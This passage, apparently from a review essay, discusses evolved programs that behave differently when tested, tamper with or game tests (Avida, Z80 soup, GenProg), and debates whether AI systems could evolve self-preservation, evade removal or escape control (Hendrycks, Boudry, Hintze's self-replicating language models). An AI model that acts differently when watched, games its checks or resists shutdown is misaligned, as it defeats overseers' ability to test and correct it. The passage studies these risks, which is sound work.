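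Mutational robustness is not self-preservation as defined here, because it leaves changes to the code in place. LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015), in *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, describe a possible replicator with no robustness, for which every mutation is fatal. If it copied itself exactly apart from mutations, all its surviving descendants would have the same code, whereas the code of a robust lineage gradually drifts.

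Robustness protects function against random damage and may also protect it against other random disturbances. *Global geometry of the genotype-phenotype map illuminates a trade-off between penetrance and mutational adaptability* (2026) finds in a mathematical model that the genotypes that show their trait most reliably also tolerate mutation best. Deliberate changes are different because whoever makes them can choose where.

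If a program has 100 instructions and needs 30 of them to function, a random change to one instruction has a 30% chance of disabling it. Ten independent random changes have a 97% chance. An attacker that can identify an essential instruction needs only one change. Robustness therefore gives some protection against a few random changes, but little against many, or against one aimed at an essential instruction.

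Robustness to mutation gives no protection against several of the attacks that evolved in soups. A BFF replicator can overwrite its whole partner, so none of the partner's code survives. A hyper-parasite in Tierra captures a parasite's processor without changing the parasite's code, so tolerance of changed code doesn't help the parasite.

Redundancy is an exception. If a program has two separate copying routines and either is enough, even an attacker that can find them has to disable both. The mixture of MOV and SPL instructions in Coreworld was an extreme case, since it did not depend on any single instruction.

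Robustness to random mutation usually doesn't hinder someone who wants to correct one of a program's functions, because they can change exactly the instructions that control it. It may even help, since an accidental mistake elsewhere is less likely to break the program. But redundancy can get in the way, because the old behaviour may continue if the editor changes one routine and overlooks another that does the same thing.

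Robustness can also slow an editor who makes random changes and keeps any that produce the desired behaviour, because fewer of the changes will have any effect. However, a robust program can accumulate harmless changes, and Wilke and Adami note that a flatter fitness landscape makes distant peaks easier to reach. Once a correction is in place, robustness may protect the new behaviour from random damage as it protected the old one.

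Selection can undo a correction even if the programs are not robust and none of them resists the editor or repairs its code. Suppose an editor corrects 99% of the programs in a soup, and the correction makes them copy 10% more slowly. The uncorrected 1% will make up half the population after about 44 generations and most of it soon afterwards. To make the correction last, the editor would have to correct every program or find a corrected version that copies at least as fast as the uncorrected one.

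## Programs that exploit the platform or behave differently when tested

Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, tried to keep selection from undoing a correction by testing every new program and removing any that copied too fast. Programs then evolved that behaved differently when they were being tested.

### Ofria's filter

The story comes from the anecdotes that Lehman and colleagues collected from researchers in digital evolution. Ofria was studying populations with high mutation rates, where a lineage could gain either by performing tasks that earned extra processor time or by becoming more robust. He wanted to study robustness alone, so he tried to stop programs from getting any faster:

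1. The system paused whenever a mutation occurred.
2. It ran the mutant alone in a separate test environment and measured how fast it replicated.
3. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system removed it.
4. Otherwise, the mutant stayed in the population.

The filter removed only programs that replicated faster than their parents in a test environment, which should have kept replication rates from rising. The rates stayed constant at first and then began to rise. Ofria eventually noticed that the test environment gave programs the same input numbers every time, while the inputs in the main population varied. Programs had evolved that stopped replicating when they received the test's numbers, so the filter did not remove them.

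Lehman and colleagues compare the programs' behavior in the test to an animal playing dead in front of a predator. The effect is similar, but the programs didn't need any information about the filter. The filter removed programs with mutations that made them faster on all inputs, but a program with a mutation that made it faster on every input except the test's stayed in the population and spread. So although Ofria had built the filter to prevent selection for speed, it selected for programs that behaved differently in the test than under normal conditions.

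If a test meant to remove fast-replicating programs misses one, it may also miss that program's descendants. When a program stops replicating on the test inputs, its offspring usually inherit the same response. They make no copies during the test either, so they pass no matter how fast they have become at replicating elsewhere.

### Why it paid to perform a task only sometimes

Ofria then gave the test environment random inputs with the same distribution as those in the main population. This helped, but replication rates still rose. Programs now only sometimes performed the tasks that made them faster, so a program could happen to skip them during its test and benefit from them afterwards.

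A small calculation shows why this works. Suppose a task doubles the number of offspring a program leaves, and a mutant performs it half the time. The mutant passes a single test with a probability of 0.5. If it passes, it leaves on average 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 times as many offspring as its parent's type. After t generations, its expected number of descendants, as a multiple of the parent type's, is

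0.5 × 1.5^t

This is 0.75 after one generation and 1.125 after two, so by then the mutant's expected descendants outnumber the parent type's, even though the filter removes half of all such mutants at the start.

If the mutant performs the task with probability p instead, the formula becomes (1 − p) × (1 + p)^t.

| How often the mutant performs the task | Chance of passing one test | Relative number of descendants after 2 generations | After 10 generations |
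|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 0.9 | 1.09 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.13 | 29 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.36 | 61 |
| Always | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Over ten generations, the most successful of these mutants performs the task nearly all the time, although the filter catches nine out of ten such mutants. In a large population, the same mutation is likely to occur repeatedly, and only one mutant has to pass the filter. If ten mutants each have a 50% chance of passing, at least one passes 99.9% of the time.

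The calculation assumes that a lineage faces the test only once, but Ofria's system tested every mutant, so any descendant with a new mutation had to pass again. If the filter tested every offspring and removed those that performed the task, the lineage would multiply by (1 − p) × (1 + p) = 1 − p² per generation, relative to the parent type. This is always below 1, so the strategy would fail.

A mutant that performs the task half the time breaks even when two thirds of its offspring are tested. If mutations occur at random, this happens at an average of about 1.1 mutations per offspring. The strategy can work at higher mutation rates if the task is more valuable. For example, if the task triples the number of offspring and a program performs it a quarter of the time, the lineage still grows by a factor of 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 per generation when every offspring is tested.

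### Measuring programs where they live

Ofria finally stopped the rise by tracking replication rates along each lineage and removing, in real time, any program that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors. Lehman and colleagues describe this method in only one sentence, but if it measured programs in the population itself, it plausibly worked because a program could pass only by copying slowly there. Behaving differently in a separate test would no longer help, and one lucky result wouldn't protect a program for long.

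The disadvantage is that the system cannot reject a program before it enters the population. This hardly matters in Avida, where a program that copies itself slightly too fast does no harm before the system removes it. It would matter much more if a single action outside the test could do serious damage.

Stopping on the test inputs fits the definition of self-preservation better than most of what evolved in Tierra or BFF, because it kept the program from being removed. Muehlhauser, in a 2021 blog post, presents the case as a real example of a "treacherous turn". The term usually refers to an AI system that cooperates while people can still stop it and turns against them once they can't. Ofria's programs also behaved differently in the test than outside it. But a usual treacherous turn depends on the system expecting to be stopped, while these programs only responded to particular numbers,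 or performed a task at random. The case is better evidence that a filter can produce this pattern without any planning. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, models a related effect, in which repeated alignment tests can spread deceptive beliefs through a population of AI models.

Lehman and colleagues don't report how many populations Ofria ran, how many evolved past the filter or what code the programs used to recognise the inputs. They gathered their anecdotes by asking on mailing lists for surprising results, received 90 submissions and published 32 as a "greatest hits" collection. The accounts are first-hand, so they are good evidence that such results can occur, but not of how often they do, because nobody counted the experiments in which programs did what the researchers wanted.

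Lehman and colleagues nevertheless conclude that surprise is common in digital evolution. They may well be right, since they describe it as common knowledge among experienced researchers. But a call for surprising stories across a field would probably bring in dozens even if surprises were rare. They suggest surveying researchers as a better way to find out.

### A cue in one register

Cicala and colleagues provide actual counts for a similar behaviour in their Z80 soup, where programs had to copy themselves and could interact more often if they calculated a polynomial correctly. As in Ofria's experiment, the same program ran both in a test and in normal conditions. The test also had a runtime penalty. A program that gave the right answers went on to interact with probability

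1 − C × k / 512

where k is the average number of steps it took in the test, 512 is the maximum and C sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty favored programs that stopped early. Under the usual setting of C = 0.3, a program that answered correctly but ran for all 512 steps had a 70% chance of interacting. With C = 0.7, the highest value that Cicala and colleagues tried, its chance fell to 30%, the same as if it had failed. Programs evolved to run a HALT instruction once they had the answer, and average running time fell as the penalty rose.

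A program that always halts before copying itself leaves no offspring, so some programs evolved to halt only in the test. They could do this because the system put a number from 0 to 15 into register D before a test but always put 0 there before an interaction. A nonzero value therefore meant that the program was in a test, and 15 of the 16 possible inputs were nonzero. A conditional jump was enough to make the program halt if the value was nonzero and continue if it was zero.

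To measure how common this was, Cicala and colleagues ran 100 simulations at each of eight penalty strengths. From the final populations, they took the programs that gave the right answer on one random input and ran each twice, once with that input in register D and once with zero there. The empty space beside the program was the same both times, so only the register could cause a difference.

In a minority of simulations, programs evolved to halt only in the test. This became more common as the penalty rose, with a rank correlation of 0.21 across the 800 runs. The correlation is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is weak, so the strength of the penalty explains little of why the behaviour evolved in some runs and not in others. Average running time fell as the penalty rose, and this correlation was much stronger, at −0.61.

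Some lineages used the same cue to skip copying during the test. In one program that calculates n², the bytes ED and B0 can run as the copy instruction LDIR, but they can also serve as data:

1. The processor reaches a four-byte load instruction whose last two bytes are ED and B0. It treats them as an address, so it doesn't copy anything.
2. It adds register D to another register. The result is zero only if D is zero.
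3. If the result is zero, as in an interaction, a jump sends execution back into the middle of the load instruction. Starting from there, the processor reads ED and B0 as LDIR and copies the program.
4. If the result isn't zero, execution continues to the arithmetic.

Skipping the copy saves 32 to 46 steps. With C at 0.3, this raises the chance of an interaction by only about two or three percentage points, so even a small advantage can lead programs to evolve to behave differently when tested.

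Nothing in this experiment selected for deceiving a filter. The test checked the program's answers and running time, and the program did calculate the polynomial. The system discarded the space that held any copy made during the test, so skipping the copying avoided wasted work and concealed nothing. Ofria's programs, by contrast, stayed in the population only because the test failed to measure how fast they were.

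The cue was accidental in both experiments. Ofria reused a set of inputs, and Cicala and colleagues needed somewhere to put the number that programs had to work on. Putting random values in register D before interactions would remove this cue, but the partner's half of the memory would still contain only zeros in a test and code in an interaction. A program could often tell the two apart by reading one of those bytes.

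### Passing the tests without fixing the program

Programs can also exploit the way a test produces its score. GenProg evolves changes to faulty software, using the number of tests that a changed program passes as its fitness function. In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) describe it as an existence proof that a system could automatically generate useful repairs for non-trivial bugs. GenProg also generated many useless repairs, and Weimer (2013) listed several in the talk *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*.

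| What the test or limit checked | What the evolved program did |
|---|---|
| Whether a web server could handle five requests, none of which needed its faulty POST function | Removed the POST function |
| Whether the output of a sorting program was in order | Always returned an empty list |
| Whether a file of output matched a file of correct answers | Deleted the correct answers and wrote nothing |
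| Whether the program used too much processor time | Slept forever, which used almost none |
| An error code that two parts of the testing software read differently | Crashed every time, which counted as a pass |

Only the deletion of the answers counts as tampering in the sense used here, because it changed the test. The other programs left the tests unchanged and exploited what the tests did not check. Adding a sixth test for the web server was enough to produce a good repair. Weimer recommends asking whether an empty program, an endless loop or a program that always crashes could pass a given test.

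According to Lehman and colleagues, many programs with perfect scores suddenly appeared after several generations, but all were obviously broken. One program had deleted the answer files when it ran, and without those files the test gave every program a perfect score. The program that deleted them therefore gained no advantage over the programs tested after it, so selection couldn't favour deleting files.

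If the system restored the files before each test, selection would favour deleting them, because only the programs that did so would benefit. Sleeping already benefited only the program that did it, since it let that program escape the processor limit without helping others escape. When tampering appears in an evolved population, it therefore matters whether it benefits only the program that tampers or all programs.

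Some of GenProg's programs did damage that couldn't have helped them. Weimer reports that some shut down the process that had launched them, and others used so much memory that Linux started killing other processes, including GenProg. Others sent the developers so much email that Amazon, whose computers they were using, issued a warning about spam. The damage probably came from random changes to code that had permission to do a great deal. The shutdowns could be mistaken for resistance to control, but a program that stops GenProg also stops the process that would have copied it.

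Weimer's talk supports what Lehman and colleagues say about GenProg, but it too is a list of memorable failures and doesn't report how many repairs were of this kind. Language models that write code have since also tampered with tests, though they don't need a population of random variants to do so.

### Crashing an opponent and using the simulator

An evolved game player crashed opposing programs without access to their code. In 1997, students in a course at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to compete at five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One entry used an evolved neural network that encoded moves in a way that let it choose extremely distant squares. Networks that chose such a square right away won many games, because the opposing programs expanded their representation of the board to include it, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit.

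A Core War bomber also wins by stopping its opponent, but it writes into the opponent's memory. The tic-tac-toe player only made a move, and the opponent's own code crashed in response. Hyper-parasites in Tierra similarly captured parasites that ran the hyper-parasites' code. The tic-tac-toe network had no information about how much memory its opponents had, and selection used only the record of wins.

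Evolved designs can also change how the platform runs, even though they can't write to it. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment with simulated soft-bodied creatures made of cells. To save computing time, the simulator used longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells. Creatures with only a few cells evolved, and their time steps were so long that their lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells back up, which gave the creatures energy to vibrate across the floor. The researchers stopped this by requiring larger bodies and changing how the simulator handled contact with the ground.

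Neither the creatures nor Avida's programs had access to the simulator or test environment they ran in. But the platform responded to the number of cells in the creatures' experiment and to the replication rate during a test in Avida's. The evolving designs controlled both, so write protection would not have prevented either exploit.

### Dying for points in Q*bert

An exploit can require the evolved player to die. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) evolved neural networks to play eight Atari games, including Q*bert, in which a character jumps between platforms and has several lives. Each network had about 1.7 million adjustable numbers. In each round, the system made 798 randomly changed variants, let each play one game, and combined the 50 highest scorers into the starting point for the next round. The game score was the only fitness function.

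One network found a bug in the game. After finishing the first level, it moved around apparently at random, and the game stayed on that level while the platforms blinked and the score rose to nearly a million. Lehman and colleagues put the previous record at about 24,000. But the network often failed to trigger the bug, and 22 of its 30 evaluation games ended with low scores. The best of the three training runs averaged about 263,000 points, roughly what eight scores of nearly a million would give when averaged over 30 games. The other two averaged about 17,000 and 5,000, so the result depended heavily on chance.

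In another solution, the network stopped progressing through the level. Its character repeatedly waited until an enemy was right beside it and then jumped off the platform. The enemy followed and died too, which earned points.

The two accounts of this behaviour disagree on whether the character lost a life each time it died. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that it did, but that killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra life. Lehman and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, write that a bug kept the game from counting the death. The first account is probably more reliable because it comes from the original paper, and it involves no bug. In both accounts, the character gained points with no net loss of lives.

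As with the evolved Core War warriors, survival mattered here only if it raised the score. Chrabaszcz and colleagues let games continue after the first death to allow strategies that spanned several lives. If games had ended there, jumping off the platform would have earned points for at most one enemy, and networks that kept the character alive would probably have done better.

The character's death also didn't remove the network that controlled it. The system kept the network because the character died at the right moments, so repeatedly jumping off the platform allowed the network's lineage to persist.

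## Whether AI systems evolve as digital organisms do

The networks that played Q*bert evolved even though an outside program copied them. Language models do not normally copy themselves either, so the question is whether copying by people and companies makes them evolve in a similar way.

### The conditions for natural selection

The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced evolution by natural selection to three conditions: members of a population differ, their successors resemble them, and some kinds leave more successors than others. None of these conditions requires DNA, random mutation or self-copying.

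The forum post *Darwin's LLMs* argues that AI models are replicators, or contain them, because Richard Dawkins defined a replicator as anything of which copies are made. A model file fits that definition, but it does not copy itself, as the narrower definition used for soups requires.

Whether AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions depends on what one counts as a member of the population.

| What gets copied | Where differences come from | What decides which ones spread |
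|---|---|---|
| One model's file, running on many servers | Nowhere, since the copies are identical | Demand for the model |
| Successive versions of a company's model | Mostly planned changes by developers | Test results, sales, cost and regulation |
| Openly released models that other people retrain | Retraining by many users | Which versions people download and build on |
| An agent's code and instructions | Edits by people or by language models | Benchmarks and users' choices |

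Identical copies of one model fail the test because they do not differ. The others pass, at least weakly. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that improves coding agents, is a clear case. Boudry explains in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that it picks an agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a new version and tests that version on coding benchmarks. The agents vary, inherit code and leave different numbers of successors, although people chose the benchmarks. In *Digital Red Queen*, by contrast, the language model only supplied mutations to Core War programs and did not reproduce.

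### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will favour AI systems that preserve themselves and gain power at people's expense. The argument has five premises:

1. Many AI systems will exist, and they will differ, because companies, armies and individuals want different things from them.
2. New systems will resemble earlier ones. Developers modify old versions and imitate successful rivals, and even a model trained from scratch reuses earlier designs and data.
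3. Some systems will spread more than others. Usefulness helps a system spread, but so can seeming useful, being hard to switch off or gaining influence.
4. Competition will weaken human control over which systems spread, since companies that check their systems carefully will lose to those that do not.
5. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads an organism's own information at the expense of others. No selfish intention is necessary.

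Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, even if some developers build altruistic ones.

The premise about variation is hard to dispute. The premise about resemblance is also true as Hendrycks states it, but the argument requires successors to inherit the specific feature that helped an agent survive, such as being hard for its operators to remove. They will inherit it if developers build them from the surviving agent, but not if the developers start again from a different design.

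To support the premise about unequal spread, Hendrycks compares an AI that is easy to deactivate with one that a company has integrated into its daily operations. People are more likely to deactivate the first, so the second persists. Hendrycks adds that an AI that does not preserve itself is, by definition, less likely to propagate. This does not follow, because a program in a soup whose copies last half as long as its rivals' can still take over if it copies itself fast enough. Likewise, an AI may sell better because customers can easily replace it.

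Hendrycks's evidence that competition erodes safety is mainly historical. IBM's 1997 chess program Deep Blue followed explicit rules that people could inspect. The deep-learning systems that replaced programs like it perform better, but their developers understand them less well. This shows that developers gave up transparency for performance, but not that they prefer systems that resist control.

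### Selection against redesign

Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) complains that the argument is purely verbal and asks for an actual model. Hendrycks does appeal to the Price equation, a standard description of how the average of a trait changes. If a population stays the same size, the equation is

change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Here z is the trait, w is the number of successors a system leaves, and Δz is the difference in z between a successor and the system it came from. The covariance is positive if systems with more of the trait leave more successors. The other term is an average that captures changes between a system and its successors, including those that designers make on purpose.

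Suppose half of a company's agents are hard to switch off (z = 1) and half are easy (z = 0). At each yearly review, the company keeps 80% of the hard ones and 70% of the easy ones, then fills the gaps with copies of the survivors. A hard agent leaves 1.067 successors on average and an easy one 0.933. The covariance between z and the number of successors is 0.033, so the first review raises the share of hard agents from 50% to 53.3%. After ten reviews, the share is about 79%.

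If the developers notice the feature and remove it from a tenth of the hard agents after each review, the other term is −0.053 in the first year. This outweighs the covariance, so the share falls to 48%. If the company instead replaces every agent with a new design, it doesn't matter which old agents survived.

### Selection by people who can see ahead

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but object that dog breeding meets them too. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient, largely by killing aggressive ones or keeping them from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich say Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses.

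Boudry and Friederich treat evolution as a matter of degree, following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. AI development is less Darwinian than most biological evolution because companies borrow from one another, which mixes the lineages of their systems, and because new versions often involve large, planned changes. Most importantly, people with some foresight decide which systems to keep. They expect developers to weed out systems that show signs of selfishness or deceit.

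They acknowledge that directed selection is not always safe. An army could breed AI systems for lethality, just as some breeders have produced vicious dogs. But they doubt that market competition necessarily makes a technology more dangerous. Flying became safer while airlines competed, because passengers cared about safety, regulators set standards and accidents ruined reputations.

A plane crash, though, is public and obviously harmful, while a feature that makes an AI agent awkward to replace may look to its users like good service. Darwin called it "unconscious selection" when breeders changed a breed without planning to, by keeping the animals they liked best. Users could do the same if they kept agents that flattered them or had become part of their routines. If developers then built new versions from the popular agents, they would select for persistence without knowing it, and so would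 have no reason to correct for it.

Even deliberate selection can go wrong in this way, as it did when Ofria's filter in Avida favoured programs that slowed down for the test. Boudry and Friederich say they know of no compelling reason to expect deception to build up over many generations of AI systems without developers responding. The Avida case provides a possible reason, since developers would not respond to a lineage that passes their test. But the Avida result depended on large numbers of random mutants, while AI companies release few versions and can study each one.

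An agent can also persist for reasons other than self-preservation. It may be hard to remove because a company has built its payroll system around it, though the agent itself may have done nothing to delay its removal. An agent that flatters people into keeping it, by contrast, does delay its removal through its own behavior.

### The dispute over breeding for intelligence

In *Evolvable AI* (2026), the biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction and decide what counts as success, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from open environments. They think AI could move from the first to the second.

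They also see a weakness in the comparison with domestic animals. Breeders selected cattle for traits such as milk production, which did not affect people's ability to control them. AI developers select for cognitive ability. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, this could make the systems better at deceiving people and escaping control.

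Boudry replies that for decades people have selected chess programs for ability without making them harder to control. This is good evidence that ability does not automatically bring a desire to escape, but weak evidence about agents with wider access, since a chess program can only choose moves. An agent that can edit files and run software has far more opportunity to interfere with its controls, whatever its reasons.

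Müller and colleagues also point out that nobody has central control over openly released models. After the original developer has selected for docility, users may select for engagement or for getting past filters. Boudry compares this to the many separate farmers and breeders who produced medieval crops and dogs, and argues that their differing aims make it less likely that all AI systems will become selfish. This argument is reasonable for traits that only some users want, but it is less reassuring about persistence, which could help a system spread among people with many different aims.

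In a later essay, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its spread does not depend on whether the deception succeeds. He cites the engineer Eric Drexler, who says that selection in machine learning acts on parameters and training methods rather than on whole systems struggling to survive. This describes a single conversation well, but if developers use people's ratings to train the next version, behaviour that earned good ratings can carry over. Hendrycks notes that raters reward what they believe to be true, so training could favour convincing falsehoods even though no system's survival was at stake.

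Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that people can judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a system fails dangerously once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of finding no failures, but a million tasks in use will produce about 100. However, selection makes a failure that tests miss more common only if systems with it leave more successors than systems without it.

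Boudry and Friederich are right that meeting Lewontin's conditions is not enough to produce a drive for self-preservation. But the selectors' foresight protects only against traits they can detect and want to remove. Neither they nor Hendrycks estimates how strongly persistence affects which AI systems developers copy, so it is hard to say whose prediction is better.

### Language models that train their own offspring

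Research on self-replicating AI has mostly been about copying a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. These copies don't evolve, because they are exact and all inherit the same behaviour, which leaves no variation for selection to act on. If someone deletes half of them, the remaining half are no better at surviving than the ones deleted.

Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, looked for ways in which a language model could reproduce with inherited differences.

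| What the offspring inherits | Source of variation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The weights, copied exactly | None | Replicates but cannot evolve |
| A text used to build and train a new model | Errors in writing out the text | Replicates, and improves under selection |
| The weights, copied with random changes | Changes made by the copying program | Dies out, stops mutating or improves slightly |
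| The text, plus some of the parent's knowledge | Errors in writing out the text | Copies the text almost exactly, but much less of the knowledge |
| The weights, plus material for further training | Changes to that material | Not tested |

In the main experiments, Hintze used models small enough to train afresh in every generation. The cycle has four steps:

1. The parent model receives the prompt "Let there be life!" and writes out a text, its genome.
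2. The system runs the genome as a program, which writes a second program for training a model.
3. The second program creates a new model and trains it to write out the same genome.
4. The new model receives the prompt, and the cycle starts again.

The genome is both the instructions for building the offspring and the text the offspring learns. John von Neumann proposed this double use of a description in his theory of self-reproducing machines. A language model chooses each character by probability, and the occasional wrong character is a mutation.

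Hintze calls the surrounding system "the box". It applies the same rules to every model and never edits a genome. It also sandboxes the programs, which have no network access and cannot start other processes or read one another's files. An offspring therefore cannot copy its parent's weights and inherits only through the genome.

### Exact copies and mutants

Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, wrote the first ancestor, which had a genome of 1,791 bytes and a network of about 1.2 million parameters. Hintze followed one lineage for three generations and sampled 20 offspring genomes in each.

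| Generation | Exact copies | Mutated copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 6 |
| 2 | 15 | 5 |
| 3 | 14 | 6 |

All 17 mutations were fatal. One misspelled the name of the file where the new model had to be saved, so the box could not find the model. The ancestor is a genuine replicator, because its exact copies had working offspring of their own.

To test whether offspring could inherit a mutation, Hintze added comments to the genome. The models copy these comments, but the computer doesn't execute them. One mutant had a changed word in a comment and still worked. All 20 of its offspring carried the change, and so did all 20 offspring of one of those offspring.

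Hintze also asked other language models to write a replicating genome. Five leading models succeeded, as did two openly available ones with about 30 billion parameters, but none of the smaller models did.

### What selection improved

The first ancestor already copied itself too well to leave much room for improvement, so Hintze had a worse one built. Its genome included 48 lines that together set features such as the network's size and how fast it learned. A mutation in one of these lines changed the model slightly without breaking the program. Only about 5.5% of the new ancestor's offspring were exact copies.

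A population of 100 models then competed for 16 generations. Each model had 40 trillion operations for training and producing offspring, and each offspring took one trillion. The ancestor used 15.6 trillion for training, leaving enough for 24 offspring. The box pooled all the offspring and drew the next 100 models at random. There was no other reward, so a model could gain only by training with fewer operations or producing more offspring that worked.

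The average share of exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92%. Two mutations account for most of the improvement. Each deleted a line break, which disabled two of the 48 lines. One made the network slightly wider, and the other made it learn faster. Two of the ancestor's 24 offspring were exact copies, compared with 12 of 21 for a model with the first mutation and 21 of 25 for a model with both.

If errors occur independently, this means they fell from about 2.9 per copy to 0.08, roughly the upper end of the ancestor's copying error rate in Tierra. Selection had also lowered mutation rates in Avida, but Hintze's models copied more accurately because selection changed how they learned. The experiment was run only once, and only 7 to 12 of the 100 models worked in generations 1 to 3, so it does not show how often a population would get through that stage.

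In an earlier population, Hintze had chosen parents by how little training they used, regardless of whether their offspring worked. A mutant that barely trained took 99 of the 100 places as a parent. Its offspring could not replicate, so the population died out in the next generation. As with GenProg's useless repairs, selection had favoured programs that scored well but did not do what the experimenter wanted.

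Hintze also tested whether a lineage could learn a task while it replicated. The genome carried 64 letters that controlled a simulated agent, which had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The ancestor's training program changed about four of these letters in each offspring, while the rest of the genome stayed fairly stable. At each step, Hintze kept a high-scoring offspring that could reproduce. The score rose from 47.5% to 100% in 107 steps.

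Parts of a genome that did not affect selection deteriorated. Another lineage carried 100 facts that had no effect on selection. After 300 steps, 26 of the lines containing those facts had mutated, and the model could answer 84 of the 100 questions, down from all 100.

### Populations that stopped mutating

Retraining every offspring takes a lot of computation, so Hintze also tried models that inherited their parent's weights. The parent model wrote out a program that copied its weights, changed a few at random and saved the result. A model's score on the block-catching task determined how likely it was to become a parent.

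Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. Average scores rose only from 50% to 57–60%. Most mutations that changed the program damaged the copying code, and at the highest mutation rate most populations died out.

Twelve populations at that rate survived by switching mutation off. Nearly all their working models wrote a comment sign in the middle of the line of code that changed the weights, so the computer ignored the rest of the line. The models had 10,761 weights, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing, so only about a third of ordinary offspring would have had no mutation. Every offspring of a model with the comment sign was unchanged, so these lineages no longer lost members to harmful mutations, but they could no longer adapt.

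Hintze then gave exact copies a fitness of zero in 80 further populations. All of them died out.

Switching off mutation keeps the code that offspring inherit from changing, so it is close to the kind of self-preservation in which code resists alteration. It did not protect any individual model from removal. None of these experiments could have rewarded such protection, because the system replaced each generation regardless of what its members did and kept the models from interfering with one another.

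### Why teaching a child model is too costly

The small models had learned little beyond their own genomes. A useful language model also has to pass on what it has learned, which is more than a genome can hold. Hintze tested whether a parent could teach this to its offspring, using Qwen3-0.6B-Base, which has 0.6 billion parameters and is among the smallest models of its kind.

The model was too small to write a replicating genome, so Hintze first trained it to produce one. This parent model then generated a large body of text. A child with random initial weights learned to predict each next token, or piece of a word, in that text with the same probabilities as its parent. The child also trained on the genome at regular intervals.

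The child learned the genome much sooner than it learned the parent's knowledge. After about a billion tokens, most of the genomes it wrote worked. After two billion, it had recovered only about a third of the parent's advantage over guessing on seven benchmarks. For example, on a test where guessing scores 25% and the parent scores 55%, the child would score about 35%.

More training would help, but perhaps not enough, because Hintze's best-fitting curve levels off at about 41% of the parent's advantage. However, a straight line fits the results equally well. The child lost the most on kinds of text that the parent rarely produced unprompted, and Hintze expects each further generation to lose more.

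Teaching one child with two billion tokens took about two days on a rented data-centre chip, at a cost of $100 to $200, or three days on a consumer graphics card. Teaching a population of 100 children with ten billion tokens each would take about four and a half years on one of these cards, and evolution needs many generations. A larger model would cost more, and the smallest model that could write its own replicating genome was 45 times the size of this one. The experiment therefore supports Hintze's conclusion that evolving a population of good copies in this way is currently infeasible, though cheaper computing or better training methods could change that.

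### Tools and organisms

Harvey (2024) argues that ideas from artificial life helped produce deep learning, but that AI researchers have overwhelmingly used them to make tools for people. In Harvey's view, such tools have no agency or motivations of their own, so any blame for the risks belongs with the people who use them.

The contrast helps separate a system's technical origins from its purpose. A neural network can resemble a brain in some ways without having needs that evolved to keep an organism alive. Ray's programs in Tierra, however, had no task except copying themselves.

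Programs can evolve without motives. The parasites in Tierra had none, yet they spread and harmed their hosts. An AI tool could also resist shutdown to finish a user's task. Boudry and Friederich set that possibility aside because it does not depend on natural selection, so their argument against evolved selfishness does not rule it out.

### What would have to change

Deployed AI systems could evolve like the programs in a soup only if their own activity produced further copies without a person deciding on each one. Boudry and Friederich compare this to domestic animals going feral. Müller and colleagues cite tests in which AI systems copied themselves, but acknowledge that this ability did not come from evolution. Systems that copied themselves would still not evolve if every copy were exact.

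The copies would also have to differ in ways that they pass on to their own copies. Hintze suggests that a model could copy its weights and then train the copy further on material the model had inherited and altered. This would take much less computation than training a new model from scratch, but Hintze did not test it. An agent's instructions and stored notes might vary even more easily, since they are short texts that can be changed without training.

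Those differences would then have to affect how many copies each system left over many generations. At present, a developer can interrupt this process by replacing a whole population with a new design. If that were no longer possible, attempts to remove the systems could select for those that are harder to remove, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

Suppose each removal attempt deletes 99% of ordinary copies but only 90% of those with an inherited trait that helps them evade removal. If one copy in 1,000 has the trait at the start, about half of the remaining copies will have it after three attempts. But the resistant copies would have to multiply tenfold between attempts just to maintain their numbers. Imperfect removal can therefore favour copies that evade it and still eliminate the whole population.

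Boudry expects an arms race that neither side wins permanently, like the contest between computer viruses and antivirus software. Some viruses alter their own code, but Boudry and Friederich note that most have no source of mutation. The history of viruses is therefore limited evidence about systems that evolve.

Even if all these conditions held, selection would not necessarily favour systems that defended themselves. In Hintze's experiments it favoured more accurate copying, and in the soups it had often favoured faster copying.

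Despite their disagreements, Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, and Müller and colleagues want people to keep complete control over reproduction. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, add that regulators need a measurable way to tell when a deployed system has become able to evolve. They would assess the whole system around a model as well as the model itself. A practical first step would be to record which version each copy of an agent came from, what changed and whether a person approved it.

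## Self-preservation and tampering measured in AI agents

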